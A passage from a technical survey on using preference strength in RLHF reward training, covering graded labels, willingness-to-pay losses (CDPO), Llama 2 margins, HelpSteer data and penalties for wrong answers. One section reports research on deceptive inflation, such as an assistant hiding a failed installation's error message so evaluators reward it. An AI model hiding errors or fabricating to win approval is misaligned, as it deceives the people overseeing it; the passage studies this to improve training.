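| Choice frequencies on one prompt, with noise whose size varies between prompts by an unknown amount | A multiplier and a constant for each prompt | No |
| Noiseless choices between gambles on one prompt | A multiplier and a constant for each prompt | No |
| Noiseless choices between whole models | One multiplier for all prompts, and a constant for each | Yes |

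The Bradley-Terry model belongs in the second row, but this depends on an assumption that the comparisons cannot confirm. Pairwise preferences can therefore contain information about strength. However, without an assumption about how the noise in people's choices relates to importance, comparisons between fixed answers to a single prompt do not determine how much an improvement matters relative to improvements on other prompts.

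## Asking people how much better an answer is

A developer can ask labellers how much better the preferred answer is, or infer it from how they choose. The table lists five ways to get such a number, which differ in what the number measures and whether it means the same thing for different prompts or labellers.

| Method | What the number means | Comparable across prompts? | Comparable across people? | Extra cost |
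|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded preference ("slightly better", "much better") | A place in an ordered list of phrases | Roughly, if the labeller uses the phrases alike everywhere | Poorly, because habits differ | Little |
| Absolute rating (such as 1 to 5) | How good one answer seems by itself | Only if "good" is the same standard for every task | Poorly, because habits differ | A judgement on every answer |
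| Willingness to pay | The most a labeller would pay to get the better answer | Yes in principle, because the unit is money | Only after rescaling each labeller's amounts | 6–10% more time, by labellers' own account |
| Response time | How quickly the labeller chose | Only between tasks of similar length and difficulty | No, because some people read faster | None |
| Agreement | The share of labellers who chose the same answer | Only if people's choices are equally noisy on every pair | It describes a group | Several labels per pair |

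### Grades and ratings

The simplest change is to offer labellers more than two options. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. Labellers chose whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The team collected three to five of these grades for each pair, coded them from −3 to 3, and averaged the three that agreed most.

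Averaging treats "much better" as three times "slightly better", although the annotators only chose between phrases. The grades also seem to depend on who gives them. They cluster around "better" in one direction or the other in the general, science and programming parts of the dataset, but around a tie in the multilingual part. One company supplied the annotators for the first three parts and another supplied the multilingual ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger grades. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. If the companies are the cause, a reward model trained on the raw grades would learn that improvements matter less in French than in English.

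The team removed the outlying grades for each pair and dropped every pair on which even the three closest grades differed by more than 2 points. The remaining grades agreed closely, with a reported weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Because kappa was calculated after this filtering, it is weak evidence of how similarly people used the scale beforehand.

Ratings of single answers have the same difficulty with scales, but they also show how raters weigh different faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.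 Goldberg's suggested scale has the opposite order, with abstaining above a wrong answer. The comparison is loose because the tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a refusal is rarely an honest admission of ignorance. Raters may also have given factual errors little weight because they missed them.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum proved that noiseless comparisons cannot always identify the best model. They propose an alternative from experimental economics, in which a labeller picks the better answer and then states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. A labeller who would pay $5 to correct dangerous medical advice and 5 cents to correct a typo values the medical correction 100 times as much. These values can be compared across prompts as long as a dollar is worth the same to the labeller each time.

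Dollar amounts aren't directly comparable across people, since a richer labeller may offer more for every improvement. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. If one labeller offers $1, $2 and $9 for three improvements and another offers $10, $20 and $90, the rescaled amounts are identical. Rescaling removes differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. It also inflates the amounts of a labeller who received mostly pairs with trivial differences.

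The CardinalPrefs dataset has over 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from a set of conversations that Anthropic released. Five people made the judgements, some of them undergraduates and others freelancers with labelling experience. Each pair in the training data has one label. On a small separate set that several people labelled, they agreed about 67% of the time. The labellers reported anecdotally that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

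Labellers said how much they would pay for an improvement but never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research for the view that stated and real payments do not differ greatly. If people overstate every amount by the same factor, the rescaling cancels it. Overstating some improvements more than others is a problem, for example if people offer more for safety than they would really give up for it. The dataset also mixes two scales, with some judgements in dollars and others in multiples of a reference improvement that counts as 1. Labellers earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to guess what the others would say.

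### Training on the amounts

If w is the amount a labeller would pay to get answer A in place of answer B, the reward model trains to reduce

loss = ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) − w )².

The best-fitting score gap is now the amount the labeller gives, and it stays finite even if A always wins. If labellers give different amounts for similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the gap equals their average. Random errors therefore tend to cancel over many pairs, but errors that labellers share do not.

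Whitfill and Slocum also give a direct version, cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model:

loss = ( β log( π(A | x)/π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x)/π₀(B | x) ) − w )².

This is the squared loss of IPO with the labeller's amount, w, in place of a fixed target. When training starts, π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is −2w, so a pair with a larger w has a stronger effect on the policy. In one pair that the paper prints, the worse answer to a question about data structures is only "#NAME?", and the amount is 6.34. In another, both answers explain what a nuclear family is, the better one more formally and fully, and the amount is 0.13. The initial slope is 49 times as steep for the data-structures pair, whereas under DPO it would be the same for both.

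On held-out pairs, CDPO's scores predicted labellers' amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. CDPO is trained to reduce this error, which gave it an advantage, but it could not have gained much if the amounts were pure noise. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, which they treat as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That argument is weaker, because the model makes an assumption about the noise in choices on a single pair, not about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

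### Three experiments with CDPO

Whitfill and Slocum tested directly whether the amounts help to choose between whole models, using two models that differ on only three prompts. Labellers compared the answers to each prompt, stated their amounts, and then chose between the two models as wholes. Training adjusted only each model's share in a mixture of the two. DPO gives the larger share to whichever model wins two of the three prompts, while CDPO gives it to the model with the larger total payment.

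CDPO identified the labeller's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. The methods gave different results in 48 cases, of which CDPO was correct in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods were counted as correct when the labeller had no preference. The figures imply that labellers sided with CDPO in 32 of the 48 cases, with DPO in 4, and with neither in 12. So the amounts by which people say one answer is better add up to something close to their overall preference, at least over three prompts. The result may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising.

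The next experiment replaced people with a reward model, which scored pairs of answers from a public dataset. CDPO received the exact difference between the two scores, and DPO received only which score was higher. Each method then trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the same reward model graded the results. CDPO achieved 50% more reward than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. But CDPO received the true margins in this simulation, without noise and in the same units as the final test. The result therefore shows how much perfect knowledge of preference strength helps, and hypothetical payments from five people fall far short of perfect knowledge.

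The last experiment repeated the training with CardinalPrefs itself. The percentages below show how often each trained model ranked held-out pairs the same way as the labeller, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
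| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum interpret the drop on style and the gain on substance as CDPO prioritizing the differences that matter. The direction of the changes fits that interpretation, but accuracy is poor. On differences of substance, both models ranked the worse answer higher more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won 55% more contests than DPO, but both models beat GPT-4 in fewer than 6 contests out of 100. The paper gives no margins of error for this table. CDPO's accuracy on all pairs varied between 34% and 65% depending on β, although CDPO did at least as well as DPO at each of the three values tried.

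None of the three experiments measured factual accuracy. Claude's category of substance combines accuracy with completeness, reasoning and following instructions. An appendix does, however, report TruthfulQA scores of 33.3% for DPO and 33.7% for CDPO, a difference of about three questions on the full set of 817. Whitfill and Slocum had not expected preference training to teach new facts. But Schulman claimed that a graded reward could teach a model when to hedge, and nothing in CardinalPrefs was designed to elicit that.

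### Inferring strength from behaviour

People tend to choose faster when one option is much better, and recording response times takes no extra effort. In Xing's tilted-bar data, response times also indicated the size of a difference better than the choices did. But long answers take longer to read, and some people are generally slower, so one labeller's 20-second choice may reflect a stronger preference than another's 10-second choice.

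The method in *ResponseRank* avoids comparing such choices. It sorts comparisons into groups within which the sign of strength should be consistent, such as all the choices of one labeller. In each group it orders the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, and it trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. If s₁, s₂, …, sₖ are the gaps in that order, training raises the probability

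P = ∏ⱼ e^(sⱼ) / ( e^(sⱼ) + e^(sⱼ₊₁) + … + e^(sₖ) + 1 ).

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of draws where higher-scoring items are more likely to be drawn early. The 1 represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. This pushes every real gap above zero, so the preferred answer scores higher. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

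Suppose a labeller strongly prefers the better answer in one pair and mildly prefers it in another. A reward model with a gap of 2 for the first pair and 1 for the second gives this ranking a probability of 0.49, for a loss of 0.72. With the gaps swapped, the probability is 0.22 and the loss is 1.53. Both versions score the better answer higher in each pair, and their total Bradley-Terry loss is the same. The method does not require specifying how many seconds correspond to a gap of 1.

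The main test used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair of answers, and compared three signs of how strongly annotators preferred one answer. The team trained each version 30 times and scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test of whether they pick better answers. Ordering pairs by how many annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Ordering them by whether annotators called their preference "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response time did poorly, perhaps because it included the time annotators spent filling in reasons and categories.

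Agreement worked best, but it has the same limits as any measure of how often people choose an answer. Giving more weight to clear-cut pairs helped the reward model predict which answer people prefer, but it is still unclear whether the gaps between its scores reflect how much the differences between answers matter. Agreement is also expensive to collect because each pair needed four annotators, although training on it matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs.

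In further tests with artificial response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as the ordinary one. On four simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot run, policies trained with it usually did slightly better, though the difference was often within the margin of error. *ResponseRank* does not report training a language model policy with these rewards, so their effect on fabrication is unknown.

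### Errors that labellers do not notice

Rescaling, grouping and more data can reduce the problems of noise and uneven scales. Fabrications that labellers mistake for fact, the case Schulman raised, are harder to deal with.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what a model did. The paper assumes that evaluators form a belief about the hidden part and choose by the average value this belief implies. Training then recovers this apparent value instead of the true one. The paper defines overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not.

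The same reasoning applies to payments. Suppose one of two answers contains an invented citation, but the labeller thinks each has a 5% chance of containing one. If the labeller would pay $10 to avoid an invented citation, the expected harm is 50 cents for each answer, so the labeller offers nothing extra for the honest one. If the dishonest answer looks more thorough, the labeller may offer a dollar more for it, and a squared-error loss will train the reward model to score it a dollar higher.

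In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software, the installation fails, and the assistant hides the error message. An evaluator who takes a clean log as a sign of success rewards the hiding. Scott Emmons, a co-author, gave a simpler example on Daniel Filan's podcast, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, of a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the truly best policy would, and the evaluator overestimates it more. With overjustification, the policy corrects the evaluator's unduly low opinion of its work but does worse work as a result, like a child who keeps carrying the broom past the television to be seen cleaning.

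Lang and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest apparent value either is truly the best or shows at least one of these faults. The proof applies to unlimited data and assumes that the same course of events always looks the same to the evaluator. They also show that a developer who knows exactly what evaluators believe can sometimes correct for those beliefs and recover the true values. To correct for fabrication this way, a developer would have to know how likely each labeller thought each claim was to be false.

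How much this matters depends on how often people miss errors. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had a language model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then planted errors in one. Three non-expert annotators compared the answers, calling 18% of the pairs ties and choosing the accurate answer in 77% of the rest. They therefore preferred the answer with planted errors in about 19% of all pairs, even though those errors were the main deliberate difference between the answers. Ordinary pairs also differ in length, tone and detail, which gives labellers more reasons to overlook a mistake.

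People miss far more errors when they have no second answer to compare. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked over 500 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, section by section. Medical experts or fact-checkers then reviewed the sections where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. Individual annotators had caught only 20–21% of the sections that ended up marked as containing an error, and all three groups did badly. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

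The true miss rate is probably lower than those figures suggest. The reviewers saw comments pointing to possible errors, which may have swayed them, and when two medical experts reviewed the same section they disagreed 19% of the time. Some of the errors the reviewers counted were also outside the original task, because annotators had been told they need not verify references. Annotators who aren't expected to look up citations will rarely discover invented ones.

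Annotators can miss errors even when they have the source text in front of them. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined summaries of news articles that experts had labelled for unsupported statements. In 44 cases, two language models both reported an error where the experts had marked none, and the new reviewers agreed with the models in 43. The experts had also marked errors where there were none. Of 40 summaries that they had marked and both models had passed, the reviewers cleared 27. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they could read the models' reasons before deciding.

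Knowing the subject helps evaluators less than knowing which errors to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholars assessed answers to scholarly questions. Only one to three of them mentioned any given type of fabrication unprompted. One noticed a false citation because it gave their own name incorrectly. With a checklist, five found invented citation details.

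Tone also affects how people judge an answer's accuracy. Hosking and colleagues had models answer in a cautious or an assertive voice and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Labellers like these would penalise a model for hedging and reward it too much for confident guesses.

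A strong preference can also be mistaken. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 answers that contained factual claims and found at least one error in 9 of them. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. That user might well have paid a lot for a false answer, and recording the amount would make the training signal worse than recording only the choice.

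Collecting more labels does not solve this if most people miss the same error. If one annotator in five looks up a citation, finds that it does not exist and gives the answer a low grade, a rule that keeps only the three closest grades will probably discard the only informed one. It is more promising to separate finding an error from judging how much it matters. Findeis and colleagues gave language model judges a tool that checks claims by web search, and a simple GPT-4o judge then picked the accurate answer 81% of the time, up from 63%. With a more elaborate prompt, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Labellers who saw the results of such a check could state how much they would pay to avoid each error, although a convincing but wrong report would mislead them too. CardinalPrefs did not include this step, so its amounts reflect only the errors that its five labellers noticed.

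## Using preference strength in the reward model's loss

A strength label affects a reward model only through the loss. CDPO fits the score gap directly to the amount a labeller would pay, but most datasets contain grades such as "much better". Researchers have put such grades into the loss in four main ways.

### Four losses for one pair

Let d be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score, and let m be the grade, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d), does not depend on m.

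Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, subtract a margin inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(d − m).

A gap of m now counts as a gap of 0 did before. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the grade instead and call the result scaled Bradley-Terry:

loss = −m · log σ(d).

This has roughly the effect of showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. A soft label replaces the certainty that the labeller chose correctly with a probability p:

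loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The developer has to decide which p belongs to which grade. One option is p = σ(m), which gives 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades and puts the lowest loss at d = m. Finally, regression trains the reward model to predict the ratings s that people gave to each answer, w and l, separately:

loss = (r(x, w) − s(w))² + (r(x, l) − s(l))².

Suppose a labeller calls one answer much better, but the reward model scores it only 1 point higher. For the regression, suppose the ratings are 4 and 1 and the model's scores are 3 and 2. The slope in the table is the change in the loss for each point added to the gap between the two scores, so a more negative slope means training pushes harder to widen the gap. The last column shows the best-fitting gap between the scores of answers A and B when 73 labellers find A slightly better and 27 find B much better.

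| Loss | Loss at d = 1 | Slope at d = 1 | Slope at d = −3 | Gap fitted to the divided labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | −0.27 | −0.95 | 0.99 |
| Margin | 2.13 | −0.88 | −1.00 | 1.55 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | −0.81 | −2.86 | −0.10 |
| Soft label | 0.36 | −0.22 | −0.91 | 0.19 |
| Regression | 2.00 | −2.00 | −6.00 | −0.08 |

Wang and colleagues object to the margin because it gives a high loss, 2.13, to a pair that the reward model has already ranked correctly, which they worry could drive the model away from correct predictions. The slopes of the losses make that unlikely for the pair itself, because the margin loss still widens the gap between the two scores, about as strongly as the scaled loss does. The two losses differ more when the reward model is wrong. The margin loss's slope never exceeds 1 in size, whatever the grade, while the scaled loss is nearly three times as steep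 for a badly misranked "much better" pair as for a "slightly better" one.

The two losses also treat disagreement differently. Under the scaled loss, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the total strength on A's side divided by the total on B's. Here the totals are 73 for A and 81 for B, so B, which a minority strongly prefers, scores slightly higher. The margin loss uses the same grades but widens the majority's lead instead of weighing one side's strength against the other's.

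When the labels for a pair all agree, the ordinary, margin and scaled losses keep falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so the grade only affects how large the gap is when training stops. If training stopped when the slope reached −0.05, the gap would be 2.9 under the ordinary loss, 4.1 with a multiplier of 3 and 5.9 with a margin of 3. With soft labels or regression, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.

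### Llama 2's margins and Llama 3's reversal

Meta used margins to train the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2-Chat, a chat model it released openly in 2023. Annotators chose the better of two answers and rated the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. Touvron and colleagues compared two sets of margins with no margin and measured how often each reward model scored the annotator's preferred answer higher on held-out pairs.

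| Stated strength | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

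Both sets of margins helped most on the clearest pairs, but the overall gain was half a point or less. Tripling the margins added another 0.3 points on the clearest pairs but lost 0.7 on the closest ones. The table has no margins of error.

The margins affected the reward model's scores more than its accuracy. Its scores became more extreme and split into a high group and a low group, and the larger margins made the split sharper. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

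Two steps in Llama 2's training limited what the policy could learn from these gaps. Before using the scores in PPO, the team whitened them, which normally means shifting and rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If half the scores are in one tight group and half in another, whitening turns them into about +1 and −1, however far apart the margins had pushed them. For most of Llama 2-Chat's five successive versions, the team used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then trains on the one that the reward model scores highest, so only the order of the scores matters.

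In another of the team's checks, three annotators each rated the same individual answers from 1 to 7. Answers with higher ratings got higher reward scores on average, which suggests that a reward model trained on comparisons can measure quality to some extent. The check doesn't show whether the difference between the model's scores for a typo and a dangerous error is the right size.

Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the team saw diminishing improvements after increasing the amount of data, but gives no figures. One plausible explanation is that with more pairs, the reward model can learn from the choices alone which features predict a confident preference. If so, the grades had been compensating for scarce data. But Llama 3's training used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers and to filter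 training data, and then tuned the policy with DPO. A reward model with better-spaced scores but the same ranking would have chosen the same answers from those samples. Meta's experience is therefore weak evidence on whether preference strength would help a policy that trains on the scores themselves.

Annotators for Llama 3 still recorded four levels of strength, but the team trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs in the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better". This filter amounts to scaling the loss by 1 for the top two levels and by 0 for the other two. Such a filter discards more data as models improve, because a better model produces more pairs of similar answers. Near-ties had already become much more common over the 14 weekly batches collected for Llama 2.

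Other developers have not settled on a method either. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest edition September 2026), Lambert writes that most teams reduce graded preferences to "chosen" and "rejected". He says that using preference strength has improved some models but has not become standard practice.

### Margins, multipliers and ratings on the same data

Llama 2's experiment tested only the margin. HelpSteer2-Preference, a predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, allows a broader comparison because its annotators rated each answer and also graded their preference between the two. Agreement on the preference grades was only moderate before cleaning, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. It rose to 0.88 after the team filtered the grades, much as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, and removed pairs whose average grade was near zero. That left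 6,766 pairs for training.

Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One was a regression model that predicted helpfulness ratings. They also trained a model with each comparison loss twice, starting first from the original language model and then from the finished regression model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one.

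| Loss | Score from the language model | Score from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training began from the language model, adding a margin did not improve on the ordinary loss, while scaling the loss raised the score by 1.2 points, nearly matching regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, provided the loss uses all the information in the labels. Combining ratings and comparisons worked best. The gain seems to come from the separate comparison labels, because a second stage that used preferences computed from the ratings scored 92.9, no better than regression alone. Extrapolating the combined model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them raised the final score to 94.1.

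These differences are small given how the team measured them. For each setting, it tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best score, which favours lucky runs. After learning that 42 training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, the team removed them and repeated the best combination without the extrapolation, and the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the overlap hardly mattered. If they are right, changing well under 1% of the prompts can shift the score by 0.4 points, so the 0.7-point gap between scaled and margin losses looks less reliable. Cleaning the grades mattered about as much as the choice of loss, since the score fell by one point when the team kept the pairs with wide disagreement.

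The score of 94.1 ranked first among more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024, but that ranking is now out of date. Lambert lists many newer benchmarks, including RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. In the *ResponseRank* experiments, using stated preference strength brought no clear gain on RewardBench 2. Those experiments did not test the scaled loss, so they do not directly contradict HelpSteer2-Preference, but they give reason to doubt that a grade reliably improves a reward model.

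The regression model's scores have an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure, because they keep the meaning of the rating scale, where 0 is not helpful and 4 is perfectly helpful. They therefore have a zero point and a unit. By contrast, the best Bradley-Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark's answers, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A fixed scale makes it easier for a developer to set the reward for "I don't know" between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The regression model's scores still reflect the annotators' habits in using the scale.

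### Strength estimated by a model

Many datasets don't grade preference strength, so some researchers estimate it with a model. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, asked GPT-4 to grade pairs from a public Anthropic dataset on four levels like Llama 2's. Training with those grades as margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's test pairs, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had graded. The paper also reports 71.7% on the same test for a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, so the baseline was weak.

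Their main proposal needs no grades from anyone. It takes the average score gap μ in the current batch of training pairs and uses it as the margin for every pair whose gap is below that average:

loss = −log σ(d − μ) if d < μ, and −log σ(d) otherwise.

If the average gap is 2, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a slope of −0.82 instead of −0.38. Qin and colleagues report that the rule improves accuracy. It also spreads scores out, which they associate with better reward models. However, a small gap may be correct. If two answers differ only by a comma, their gap will be below average, and the rule will push their scores further apart even though the difference barely matters.

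*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a loss with a margin that varies from pair to pair. Reward models estimate how strong each preference is, and a higher estimate raises the required gap between the two answers' scores. Adding the margin to all the data improved preference modelling. On the pairs with the strongest estimated preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly because the gaps were already large. Combining it with soft labels worked better. Soft labels made the training loss fall more slowly on those pairs, which, according to the paper, helped the model learn more general features.

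One objection is that these estimates contain no new information from people, because the first reward model calculates them from the same choices that the second one trains on. If spelling corrections win 99% of the time, the first model gives them a large gap, and the second is trained with a large margin for them. Any mistake the first model makes about importance carries over to the second. For example, a citation gets a small margin when labellers fail to check it.

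The objection is right about importance, but the estimates may still help a reward model predict choices. A single label is noisy, and an estimate that pools thousands of similar pairs can show which labels are probably errors. Reward models also start as language models, so they may have learned from text that poisoning is worse than a typo. GPT-4's grades add this kind of outside knowledge more directly. But two developers with identical comparisons and different priorities would get the same grades from GPT-4, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still applies to these methods.

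### Margins in direct preference optimisation

The same losses work in DPO, where β · log(π/π₀) serves as an answer's score. A margin turns its loss into

loss = −log σ( β log( π(w | x)/π₀(w | x) ) − β log( π(l | x)/π₀(l | x) ) − m ).

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* traces this version to a 2024 method called ODPO, which calls the margin an offset. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is −σ(m), so the slope for a "much better" pair is only 1.3 times as steep as for a "slightly better" one, compared with 3 times under the scaled loss.

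How far the policy must move to meet a margin depends on β. With β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the other to grow by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. With β = 0.001, the factor is e³⁰⁰⁰. A short training run on normal answers will make very little progress toward such a factor, so the loss's slope stays close to −σ(m) and the margin acts as a mild multiplier.

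This may be why the choice of loss made so little difference when Wang and colleagues tried all three in DPO, with β = 0.01 for the ordinary version and 0.001 for the others. On Arena-Hard, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points on each side. These differences are too small to support Wang and colleagues' claim that the scaled version is the best, which they treat as support for modelling strength. All three versions also scored below the 55.7 of the model they started from, though they improved on it in two other tests. Reinforcement learning with the team's best reward model raised the Arena-Hard score to 85.0, but they did not repeat that run with an otherwise identical reward model trained without strength.

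If preferences are noisier on one prompt than on another, "much better" may not mean the same thing on both, so using a fixed margin across prompts can be a problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* (September 2026) gives each prompt a scale q and tests two ways of using it. The first divides the score gap by q and then subtracts the margin, so a noisier prompt needs a wider gap. The second subtracts the margin before dividing, so the required gap stays the same and the loss responds less sharply around it. With a gap of 2, a margin of 1 and a q of 2, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.5.

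The paper's theorem states when the second version can separate the scale from the rewards. It is possible unless one could assign a number h to each answer so that every margin equals the difference between the two answers' numbers,

m = h(preferred answer) − h(other answer).

If the answers can be assigned numbers whose differences equal the margins, the rewards can absorb the margins and the scale can take any value. In the earlier example with three answers, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 fit margins of 1, 1 and 2, but no numbers fit 1, 1 and 3. For a single pair with margin m, the numbers m and 0 always fit, so one comparison cannot determine the scale. Most prompts in the datasets used have only one pair.

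The condition also applies to exact comparison scores, but annotators supply only phrases, which the paper codes as equally spaced numbers by default.

In practice, the method estimates the scale by pooling data across prompts. It trains five preliminary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and scores each pair with the policy that was not trained on its prompt. A small network then learns to predict the scale from features of the prompt, with predictions restricted to between 1/2 and 2. According to the paper, this scale may reflect the preliminary policies' errors as well as noise in people's preferences.

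The best version also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length, because the ratio sums more terms for longer answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, after adjusting for ties, with a reward model as judge. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, it won 21.6% of comparisons against a reference model, while DPO won 16.4%. These main results do not isolate the benefit of knowing preference strength, because the margin, the scale and the treatment of length all change together.

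### Accuracy on preferences and accuracy on facts

Nearly all these results concern how well a reward model predicts preferences, or how often a model judge prefers the trained policy. When labellers miss fabrications, a reward model that predicts their choices more accurately will reward fabrication more reliably. This is an exception to Touvron and colleagues' argument that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. In their human evaluation, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on factual questions, but in some cases the annotators were choosing by style between two correct answers. The team cautioned that the result did not measure how often either model hallucinated.

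Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference explained their graded preferences in writing, and Wang and colleagues had a language model classify what each explanation discussed. It classified 64% as discussing how informative the answers were and 16% as discussing how truthful they were. Annotators may not mention truthfulness when neither answer seems false, so the 16% figure doesn't show that they cared little about it. But if a grade mostly reflects informativeness, it won't teach a policy much about how serious a confident error is.

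The same dataset contained a more direct signal of correctness, which annotators rated separately from helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The team built its final reward model on the helpfulness-only model. RewardBench covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, but has no separate category for factual accuracy. A developer worried about fabrication might have accepted a score 0.6 points lower to keep a separate correctness rating, and could then have penalized incorrect answers separately.

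## Penalties for wrong answers and the confidence at which a model should answer

A developer who penalises incorrect answers separately has to choose the size of the penalty, which determines how sure a model should be before it answers. A ranking of answers does not record how much worse a wrong answer is than the alternatives.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a developer can check answers against known facts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −L. This is a ternary reward, meaning one with three levels. If the model's guess is right with probability p, answering earns on average

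p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), which is the odds of being right at the threshold. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident therefore needs a penalty of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Average reward for answering when 60% sure | Average reward for answering when 95% sure |
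|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.95 |
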